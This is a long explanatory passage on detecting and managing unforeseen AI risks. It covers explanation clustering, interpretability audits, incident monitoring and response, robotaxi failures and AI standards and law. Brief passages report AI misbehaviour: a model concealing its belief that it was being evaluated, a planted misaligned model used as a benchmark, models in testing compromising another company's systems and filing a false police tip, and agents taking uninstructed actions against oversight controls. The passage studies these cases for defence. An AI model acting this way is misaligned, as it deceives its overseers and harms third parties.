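The best case for local explanations is that nobody has to use them one at a time. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the attribution maps of many images to show what strategies a model has learned. It works roughly as follows:

1. Calculate an attribution map for every image in a large collection.
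2. Let software group the maps that resemble one another.
3. Look at a few images from each group and ask whether the model's strategy makes sense.

The best-known discovery from this line of work is an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that the clustering needed no prior knowledge of the shortcut. This is an advantage in the search for unforeseen risks, because the analyst has to recognise a strange strategy but not predict it.

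The classifier would have done well in an ordinary test, because test images often contain the same shortcuts as the training images. Delzer and Bender write that audits with explanation methods have repeatedly uncovered faults in otherwise accurate models. Their medical examples of shortcuts include a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, and cancer detectors that picked up how a particular laboratory stained its samples.

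The grid company could do the same with its alarms. Suppose it calculates Shapley values for 10,000 past alarms, and the software finds a group of 900 in which the hour of day lowered the score by more than ten points. A shift manager looking at this group would probably recognise the night shift's habits, even though no single explanation had stood out.

It matters that the software groups the explanations rather than only averaging them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that combining attributions across a dataset can hide shortcuts that appear in different places or only in some images. For example, if the hour raises the score by 15 points at half the substations and lowers it by 15 at the other half, its average contribution is zero.

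Clark and colleagues' experiment seriously challenges the horse example, because the map might have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had ignored it. A large group of similar maps does not rule this out, since every image with a tag could produce such a map. But an engineer can remove the tag and see whether the answer changes, just as the grid company can rerun an alarm with the hour changed. Clustering seems valuable for suggesting which changes to test, but much less reliable as proof of what a model has learned.

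Clustering also has trouble with rare cases. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained a shortcut, and found that it struggled when features were complex or when very few images broke the usual pattern. These are the images that show whether a model depends on the shortcut, and they are scarce in most safety-critical data. However, methods that used explanations to correct faulty models generally did better than methods that did not. The most consistent one added counterfactual examples to the training data.

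### Putting a model's internal activity into words

Other researchers look inside the model, where they may find things that its written reasoning leaves out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of language models to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. One model describes a list of numbers from inside the tested model, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the numbers.

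Anthropic used this tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Audits that can count only stated suspicions miss these cases. On a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

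These results are the strongest evidence that explanations of internal activity can help find faults nobody has listed, but the tool was used within a wider investigation. Each description covers the model's activity at one point, so investigators must choose which points to examine and then check the findings by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. The training also does not explicitly reward truthful descriptions. Success on a model with a planted fault again does not show how often the tool raises false alarms.

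Lindsey's update of December 2026 reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand a network's mechanisms completely and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving practical, and Anthropic already runs monitors that build on it. But the team says its tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The grid company therefore has good reason to use such a monitor as an extra check while keeping the conventional interlock.

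The company may be unable to use these tools unless the vendor cooperates. Anyone with access to the system can change an input and watch the output, but reading the model's internal activity requires access to the model itself. A contract could give an outside assessor that access without giving the model to the company.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

The EU's AI Act treats explanation and risk management as separate obligations. Article 86 covers certain decisions that a deployer (an organisation using an AI system) makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. A person affected by such a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, in a way the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental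 rights.

Suppose an electricity retailer refuses a customer a contract because of an AI credit score. The customer could ask what part the score played and what the main reasons for the refusal were. The answer may help the customer correct a mistake or challenge the decision. Article 86 does not require the retailer to say how often the system is wrong about other customers, or to collect its explanations and look for a pattern. A consumer group that gathered 500 explanations might find a pattern, much as clustering explanations can reveal a shortcut that a model has learned.

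Article 86 excludes high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, a category that covers safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating. If the grid company operated in the EU and its alarm system counted as such a component, a family that lost power after a bad recommendation would have no right under this article to learn why. The vendor would still have to manage the system's risks under Article 9, whether or not anyone asked for an explanation.

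The exclusion makes some sense, because a switching action affects thousands of people at once and a detailed account of it could help an attacker. But it also removes a possible source of warnings. If a hospital had asked why its power took so long to return, the company might have found the alarm in twelfth place. The company can keep this source by voluntarily investigating such questions and answering them without the sensitive details.

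## Learning of new risks after deployment

When a hospital asks why its power took so long to return, the question may reveal a risk that every earlier assessment missed. The grid company has to notice such signs, find out what they mean and change its safeguards before the problem recurs with worse results. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review to report on how organisations monitor AI systems in use. It found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as incident monitoring and field studies, so practice in this area is far from settled.

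### What monitoring can notice

Software can check whether each input lies inside the domain of use. For example, it can compare a voltage with the range in the training data, or compare the current entering a line with the current leaving it. Comparing the currents would expose a frozen reading at one end of the line. The software would also have to compare each time stamp with the message's arrival time to catch a drifting clock.

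Performance takes longer to measure, because someone has to establish afterwards which recommendations were wrong. In an illustrative case, engineers review all 1,400 recommendations a week and normally find that about 18 (1.3%) were wrong. If errors are independent, the count will typically vary by about four either way, so the company might investigate any week with 31 or more. An ice storm that raised the error rate to 12.6% would produce about 176 errors, far above that threshold. A rise to 1.8% would produce about 25, and the chance of reaching 31 in any given week would be only about one in seven. Adding up the excess over the usual 18 across several weeks would reveal a slow decline in performance sooner.

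Dispatchers' decisions are available immediately. If they normally reject 3% of recommendations but reject 12% of those for one substation, an engineer should visit it. A falling rejection rate is harder to interpret, since the system may have improved or the dispatchers may have stopped checking. The company could test whether dispatchers are still checking by giving them some bad recommendations in a simulator.

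Near misses, which could easily have caused harm but did not, are probably the most informative signal. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. Dispatchers may not report near misses because they fear blame or because nothing happened. If the conventional interlock logs every attempt to close a breaker while a crew is on the line, the company gets a record that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report.

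### Missed events and false alarms

A monitor usually gives each recommendation a suspicion score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Suppose that in 100 days the grid system makes 20,000 recommendations, of which 20 are dangerous. Three possible thresholds might perform as follows (all figures illustrative):

| Threshold | Dangerous recommendations caught | Dangerous recommendations missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
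|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 2 | 999 | 1.8% |
| Medium | 14 | 6 | 200 | 6.5% |
| High | 8 | 12 | 20 | 29% |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low catches four more dangerous recommendations and adds about 800 false alarms. If each false alarm takes five minutes to check, each additional catch takes about 17 hours of work. That work is worthwhile to prevent a repair worker's death, but only if dispatchers keep checking carefully when 98% of alarms are false. A sensible compromise is to use the low threshold for recommendations that restore power after a repair, and a higher one for the rest.

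In reality, the company would not know how many dangerous recommendations its monitor had missed, and a random sample of the unflagged recommendations would probably contain none of them.

### A near miss on the grid

Suppose a tree falls on line 22 during a night storm. The clock at one substation is three minutes fast, so a "fault cleared" message from an earlier fault appears to come after the message that reports the tree. The AI system concludes that the line is clear and recommends closing the breaker. The monitor raises no alarm, but a dispatcher who has just spoken to someone standing near the tree rejects the recommendation and reports it.

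Resetting the clock will destroy the best evidence of what went wrong, so the company should first copy the messages with their time stamps and arrival times, the model version, the dispatcher's screen and the recording of the telephone call. It should also save the maintenance schedule as it stood that night, because staff will have changed it by morning.

Operators cannot wait for the investigation before limiting harm. The shift supervisor switches off recommendations for that substation and leaves the alarm ranking on. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without stopping production, and what would happen if they did nothing. On the grid, switching off recommendations slows the return of power, while leaving them on could energise a line with a tree on it. The supervisor also needs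 the authority to make this choice without a manager's approval, including at night.

Next, the engineers have to decide whether the hazard is new. They can check whether an existing safeguard or test should have caught it. If so, that safeguard or test failed and needs repair. In this case, the hazard list includes frozen readings but not wrong clocks, and no test varied the clocks, so the hazard is new to the company.

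The engineers do not yet know whether they are dealing with an accident. In a talk at a NIST workshop on AI incidents, McGregor distinguished between unintentional harms, attacks on AI systems, and misuse. The clock may be wrong because a satellite receiver failed or because an intruder changed it, so the company should investigate both possibilities until it knows the cause.

Once they know what to look for, the engineers search the past year's records and find 13 earlier bad rankings with the same cause (illustrative). *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar case from 2026, in which OpenAI ran a security evaluation without enough safeguards to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. Developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Searching old records for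 each new hazard takes little work and shows how often the monitor failed.

The company then informs the vendor and other utilities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting (a formal notification to a designated government body) from information sharing (an ongoing exchange meant for collective learning and prevention). A near miss may not meet the threshold for a formal report, but other utilities that hear of it can check their clocks the same week. Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act set separate monitoring and reporting duties.

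Finally, the engineers revise the hazard list and the tests. The entry "A substation's time stamps differ from the true time" has about the right scope, and the engineers can test it by replaying 50 old storms with each clock shifted by between one second and five minutes. "The clock at substation 31 is fast" is too narrow, since the next clock may be slow, and "Bad data" is too broad to test. The engineers should also look for anything else that never varied in the ten years of archives, such as the units of measurement or the names of the sensors. The company switches the recommendations back on only after the system has passed the new tests.

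### The October 2026 key practices

The US agencies NIST, NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) have published voluntary guidance on a narrower class of incidents, in which an AI agent does something nobody told it to do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, although its practices may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

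A "control incident", in the agencies' definition, occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to define the task or to ensure human oversight. It counts whether or not it affects anyone outside. A control near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The ten practices fall into five stages:

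| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; stop the undesired activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen controls before the agent resumes work |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public |

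The preparation stage includes drills, channels for outsiders to report incidents, and criteria for rating their severity. The agencies leave a common severity score for future work, so two companies may grade the same event differently. According to Hoefer's summary, the later stages include reconstructing what the agents did, keeping tamper-resistant logs, finding the root cause and writing an after-action report.

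The near miss on line 22 would not count as a control near-miss, because the operator wanted a recommendation and the grid system gave a wrong one. A misleading crew note planted by an attacker would not count as the primary cause of a control incident either, because the agencies treat adversary-directed actions as instructed. The definition is reasonable for studying agents that exceed their instructions. But the grid company would miss most of its surprises if it logged only events that fit it, so the broader definition from NIST's workshop suits the company better.

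The agencies' descriptions of control incidents vary slightly. In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes them as actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent, so someone who reads only the release might not count a breach that stayed inside a test environment. The NSA urges all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, and considers them particularly crucial for those that protect national security systems.

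Incident reporting may soon become less voluntary. Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers in October 2026 to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that an official is designing the disclosure process.

### Gaps in incident management

The workshop took place in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. It responded to a federal plan, which *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes as calling for preparations to minimise the impact on critical services or infrastructure if AI systems fail. The resulting report, NIST IR 8621, covers gaps in preparedness and response. NIST's November 2026 summary lists the areas that need work, including monitoring and evidence collection, information sharing, resources to help model developers prepare, and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

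The last of these would have caused trouble on line 22. The grid company holds the message records, the vendor holds the model, and another firm may maintain the clock. If no contract specifies who keeps the evidence and who leads the investigation, each may wait for the others to act.

NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. Nelson (2026) explains in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that the current version is for cybersecurity incidents. It fits an attack on an AI system well, but a company has to adapt it if its system fails because of an honest mistake.

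Late detection is another problem. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police, who learned of it in early October, criticised the delay of roughly two months. Nearly all of that time passed before detection, so a strict deadline for reporting known incidents would have helped very little. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) states that the company has briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved in this and similar cases. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also restricted some types of internet access during testing.

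Companies also have a reason to write vague reports. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Legal protection for near-miss reports might encourage candour, though it could also shield a company that ignored clear warnings. One way to reduce that danger is to protect the report but not the underlying logs.

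### Robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company. Many of Waymo's taxis stopped and blocked traffic.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops and occasionally request a confirmation check before proceeding. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports Waymo's statement that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals on the day of a major power failure. But the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer. As the outage continued, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park.

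Each car's request was a sensible precaution, but the failure occurred because thousands of cars and signals depended on the same limited support. Suppose a support team can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive. After an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to reach the front of the queue. Testing one car at one dark signal would never reveal this backlog. The grid company has the same weakness, because a dispatcher who can properly check 30 recommendations an hour may receive 200 in a storm.

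Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled signals. That may be right, but it is the operator's own account. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. It suggests that these jams may be hard to clear if a company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system.

Afterwards, Waymo updated the software across its fleet so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and first-responder training. These changes address the hazard that had appeared, but the wider hazard of many cars stopping at once in an emergency was harder to remove. Waymo cars stalled again during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for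 major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The regulator narrowed the system's permitted uses after experience showed that one of them was unsafe. This measure is blunt, but it works before anyone fully understands the failure. The grid company could write similar limits into its operating rules, for example by suspending recommendations in any region that has had two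 unexplained near misses in a month.

### Resilience when prediction fails

Resilience is the ability to keep essential services running, or restore them quickly, when something fails. It is especially useful against unforeseen risks because much of it works whatever the cause, including the successful attacks that Vassilev advises operators to expect. The grid company's illustrative loss of 8,000 customer-hours a year assumed a two-hour blackout. If rehearsed procedures restore power in 30 minutes, the loss falls to 2,000, even if the company never predicted the cause.

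In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want operators to act now because reversing course will become difficult and very expensive once AI is deeply embedded. The comparison is a persuasive reason to act early, but it does not establish which measures are worth their cost.

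Manual fallback is an obvious measure, but people lose the skill if they don't practise it. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene. A dispatcher who has not ranked alarms by hand for three years will probably do it badly in a crisis. The grid company could run one shift a month without the AI system and accept slightly slower work.

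The fallback must also work without grid power. Pendleton and colleagues note that AI depends on the same infrastructure it helps to run, including power, water and telecommunications. If a blackout cuts power to the data centre that runs the alarm system, dispatchers lose the system when they need it most.

Limiting a system's authority limits the damage an unknown fault can do. The grid system can only recommend actions, and NIST, NSA and CISA similarly advise giving agents no more access than their tasks require. Operators come under pressure to relax such limits once a system has performed well for a year, but a year without failures is weak evidence that rare failures won't occur.

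Supplier diversity is harder to achieve than it appears, because two alarm systems from different vendors may share a foundation model or a data centre and fail together. Pendleton and colleagues worry about the concentration of AI investment in a handful of companies, and say that several large cloud outages have already shown the danger of relying on a few providers. For a company of this size, a simple alarm list sorted by fixed rules is probably a better backup than a second AI product, because it is cheap and unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the first.

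Companies need to rehearse recovery plans as well as approve them. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary on federal cybersecurity, points out that a completed assessment cannot show whether today's defences and response procedures will work together. In CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, companies and government talked through AI security incidents. In the second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for working together. Such discussions can reveal missing telephone numbers and unclear responsibilities. The company also has to switch off the AI system in a realistic simulation to find out whether the night shift can manage a storm without it.

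### When the first failure could be catastrophic

Learning from incidents may come too late if the first one is a disaster. A company cannot use trial and error to discover which recommendations would kill a repair crew, and resilience cannot reverse a death.

Defenders of incident learning reply that smaller failures often come before serious ones. As an illustration, if dispatchers catch nine out of ten bad recommendations of a new kind, the first one has a 90% chance of being a near miss. A near miss helps only if someone reports it. If dispatchers report all of them, the chance that a report arrives before the first accident is also 90%, but if they report one in five, it falls to 64%. Good reporting therefore has measurable value even when accidents are rare.

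But these figures hold only if dispatchers can recognise bad recommendations. In the case of the repair that overran, the dispatcher and the AI system both relied on the same outdated schedule, so the first failure could easily have been fatal. Near misses give the least warning when the system and its human check share a source of error. The company should look for such shared sources before approval and add an independent check for each one, such as the crew leader's own sign-off.

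After a small failure, regulators can also demand more than a repair of its immediate cause. After the San Francisco blackout, the autonomous-vehicle expert Philip Koopman said that a company that handles a blackout badly should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes him as calling regulators "derelict" if they do not require such proof. His approach uses a moderate incident to prevent a much worse one, so it works only if the moderate incident happens first and someone sees the connection.

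The objection therefore holds against any plan that relies only on learning after deployment. Where a first failure could be catastrophic, the company has to limit the damage in advance, without knowing what the cause will be. For the repair crew, this means fitting the interlock before the AI system goes live. For the grid, it could mean setting a fixed limit on how many customers a single recommendation may put at risk, and having a second dispatcher check anything above that limit using separate information.

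## How risk, sensitivity and transparency assessments shape standards

Safeguards are harder to drop when a law, standard or contract requires them, and most such requirements are based on an assessment of risk, sensitivity or transparency. A grid company that fits an interlock on its engineers' recommendation alone can remove it two years later because it slows the dispatchers down.

### From assessment to requirement

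Risk assessment determines which systems a rule covers and how strict it is. EU lawmakers, for example, listed the uses they considered most dangerous, such as credit scoring and safety components in the electricity supply, and put most of the AI Act's duties on these "high-risk" systems. Sensitivity assessment provides the numbers used in testing. Transparency assessment determines what evidence a company must keep and who may see it.

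| Assessment | What it settles | Example for the grid (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Which systems the rule covers, and how strictly | A bad recommendation could kill a repair worker, so the strictest tests apply |
| Sensitivity | Test conditions, thresholds and retest intervals | A clock error of 20 seconds changes the top alarm, so clocks must stay within 10 seconds |
| Transparency | Evidence to keep and show | The vendor keeps every test record, and an auditor may rerun any test |

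The retest interval depends on the threshold. If a clock that has lost its satellite signal drifts by up to one second a day, it could reach the 10-second limit in ten days, so someone must check it at least that often. If an update then makes the ranking sensitive to an error of only six seconds, a standard that requires a check every ten days is no longer adequate, because the clock could reach that error in six. It is safer to tie the interval to the measured sensitivity, much as draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 ties the frequency of robustness tests to risk.

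Regulators can also keep the assessments separate, so that good paperwork cannot make up for poor testing. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) wrote a framework for its examiners that has separate components for risk classification and criticality, testing, auditability, and transparency. It also illustrates how to sort banks' SI systems into risk tiers.

### One requirement, from a near miss to an audit

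Suppose the near miss on line 22 leads to a clause in an international standard. The grid company tells other utilities about the fast clock, and six of them find the same fault in their records. A committee of experts now has evidence that the problem is common, and replays of past storms show how large a clock error each system can tolerate. The committee drafts this clause: *the provider shall test the system with the time stamps of each data source shifted by up to five minutes, and state the largest shift that leaves the top alarm unchanged*.

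Vendors then comment that five minutes is excessive and would triple the cost of testing. A railway engineer wants the clause to cover signalling systems too. Such comments can improve a requirement or lead to its removal. NIST published a first draft of a cybersecurity profile for chip factories in February 2025 and a second in December 2026 (NIST, 2026). In response to comments, it removed the tables that graded criticality and made it clearer that the profile is voluntary. The profile is not an AI standard, but it shows that 22 months can pass between two drafts and that a grading of risk may be dropped during revision.

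NIST decides on its own documents, while national standards bodies vote on those of ISO and IEC. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the only voters are 30 participating members and they split 20 to 10 in favour, the draft meets the first condition but fails the second. The committee therefore has a strong reason to weaken a clause that a sizeable minority dislikes, for instance by replacing "five minutes" with "a suitable period".

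The grid company could write the published clause into its next contract straight away. The clause would have legal effect under the AI Act only if the European standards bodies adopted it in a standard and the European Commission cited that standard in the Official Journal.

An auditor asks the vendor for the test records, reruns five storms with shifted clocks, and checks whether the grid company has kept its clocks within the stated limit. This can reveal that the vendor tested an older version of the software, or that the company never checks its clocks. But an auditor who follows the clause will not ask what happens when a substation starts reporting volts instead of kilovolts.

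### NIST's framework

NIST designed its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 to address new risks as they emerge, so it contains no fixed list of hazards. It groups an organisation's work under four functions. *Govern* covers responsibilities and culture, *Map* covers the context and its risks, *Measure* covers analysing and tracking those risks, and *Manage* covers responding to them.

Several outcomes under these functions directly concern unforeseen risks. They include regularly identifying and tracking unanticipated and emergent risks based on the system's actual performance in use, having procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk, and documenting the risks that the organisation cannot measure. If a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring, NIST says development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation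 can manage the risk.

The framework's weakness is that it sets no minimum for any of this. The grid company could meet the outcome on unknown risks with everything it did after the near miss, or with only a one-page procedure that nobody reads. NIST expects an organisation's risk tolerance to change as systems, policies and norms change, which is a good reason to give every approval an expiry date.

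The picture NIST published with the December 2026 draft of version 2.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework still shows four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A company that has organised its work around them therefore probably won't have to start again. While the draft is open for comment, version 1.0 remains the sensible version to write into a contract.

### ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk. It adapts the ISO 31000 process, in which an organisation sets the scope, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks, monitoring and reviewing throughout. An annex lists sources of risk, including a complex environment, lack of transparency, the level of automation, machine learning and immature technology. The grid team could use these as prompts, much like the guide words in HAZOP. "Complex environment" might lead the team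 to consider ice storms, but the list has no entry that would direct it to clocks.

ISO 31000 is written for organisations of every kind, so it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Under that definition, the loss of a contract and the death of a repair worker are both risks to the company. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) consider ISO 31000 less relevant to advanced AI because it defines risk by an organisation's objectives, while the people harmed may be outside the organisation. They prefer ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, which defines risk only in terms of harm.

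*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 23894 also mainly addresses narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task. This matters little for a system that ranks alarms, but it becomes a problem if the vendor adds a general-purpose language model to read crew notes, because the model can do many things outside its documented task.

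### What the EU AI Act requires before and after release

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, here the vendor, to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The process works as follows:

1. Identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using the system as intended.
2. Estimate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
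3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in the monitoring data collected under Article 72.
4. Adopt measures against the risks identified in step 1, so that the residual risk is acceptable.

The provider also has to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it set beforehand.

Risks that monitoring reveals are known risks when the process repeats, so step 4 covers them then, even though it refers only to the risks from step 1. Reasonable foreseeability therefore limits what the vendor must anticipate, but does not excuse it from addressing a problem it has since found. The vendor might have argued before the near miss that nobody could expect a clock to reverse the order of two messages, but it has to deal with the clocks now that this has happened.

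How well this works depends on Article 72, which requires providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use. The monitoring must be proportionate to the system's risks, but a provider will judge those from the risks it already knows about. A system with few known hazards may therefore get light monitoring that misses others.

The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse but not reasonably foreseeable risk. A court or regulator would probably ask what a competent vendor knew or could have found out. Each published incident adds to what vendors are expected to foresee. For example, once utilities have shared the story of line 22, no other vendor can plausibly call clock errors unforeseeable.

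In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a sharper test to the Act. It banned, among other things, AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system is not meant for this, the ban applies when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Providers must also correct observed or reported misuse. Testers can check directly whether an outcome is reproducible. A similar rule for critical infrastructure could require a vendor to fix any dangerous recommendation that a customer can reproduce, whether or not anyone should have foreseen it.

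### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The provider generally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 for the disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

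The near miss on line 22 would not qualify, because nobody came to harm. Even a two-hour blackout might not, since the vendor could argue that the disruption was not irreversible because the power came back. Article 73 will therefore bring few early warnings from the grid. The vendor has to get those from its own monitoring or its customers.

### Which systems the Act covers

All these duties depend on whether the alarm system is a safety component, a term the 2026 amendment narrows. The European Union explains that a system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that only assist users, improve efficiency or add convenience do not count.

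This is a reasonable way to keep harmless software out of the high-risk class, but it gives the vendor a lot of influence over its own obligations. If the vendor describes the product as "decision support for dispatchers", it can argue that the system merely assists users, even though a bad recommendation may kill someone. The 2024 definition also covered components whose failure endangers people or property, and the grid company's lawyers would need to establish how far the new wording still covers them. The company should also have the vendor state the intended purpose in the contract, with explicit mention of the safety of repair crews.

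Outside scrutiny is also limited. The Act lets providers of AI for critical infrastructure carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The amendment confirms that manufacturers of products with built-in high-risk AI may rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside assessor where the law on that product allows it. The wording of a standard matters more in these cases because no independent assessor has to look beyond it.

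### Dates and the missing standards

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems:

| Duties | Systems | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and incident reporting (Articles 72 and 73) | High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2026 |
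| Main high-risk duties, including Article 9 | Stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Main high-risk duties, including Article 9 | High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the 2027 date, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives both later dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a policy tracker, gives the 2026 date. On that reading, a manufacturer has to collect monitoring data for two years before it must run the risk management process meant to use them. This order is odd but has some use, since the process would start with two years of evidence.

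The start date of the grid vendor's own monitoring duties is less clear. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the duties the EU postponed. However, Cuatrecasas reports that the postponement also covers the section that determines which systems are high-risk. Until that section applies, a stand-alone system arguably isn't high-risk in law. The vendor would be wise to start monitoring anyway. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. That gives the vendor a reason to patch an old system rather than redesign it.

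Late standards were one reason for the delay. Danish Standards reports a wish to have standards, common specifications and guidelines available before the requirements apply. The European Union acknowledges that late standards and slow national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European standards bodies are working on risk management, logging, robustness and other subjects, and in October 2025 they released a draft on quality management, prEN 18286, for public enquiry. A finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the grid company should look for the citation and not rely on a vendor's statement that it "follows the EU standard".

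The EU also wants standards that combine the AI Act with existing product laws. These are supposed to build on harmonised standards already cited in the Official Journal, so any delay to the basic standards also delays the combined ones.

### Defence and national security

The Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. If a defence ministry bought a copy of the alarm system only for its bases, the Act would not apply to that copy unless the ministry later passed it to a civilian utility. The grid company remains covered even if a naval base is among its customers, because its system also serves civilian customers.

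In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published rules for military AI in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The document binds the ministry's own organisations and applies to suppliers through their contracts. The ministry's organisations must assess risks throughout a system's life and appoint senior officers responsible for AI. More serious risks need approval at a higher level.

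British defence also relies on safety cases. The ministry's definition, which Touzet and colleagues quote, limits the safety argument to "a given application in a given environment". This offers some protection against unforeseen risks. If the ministry moved the alarm system from a base in southern England to one in the Arctic, the old argument would no longer cover it, even if nobody could name a new hazard.

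In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version requires realistic tests, including tests against adversaries who adapt, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. After a change to the system, engineers must retest its safety features. These testing requirements are stricter than any in NIST's framework. But the directive does not cover a system that ranks alarms at an air base, because it is not a weapon.

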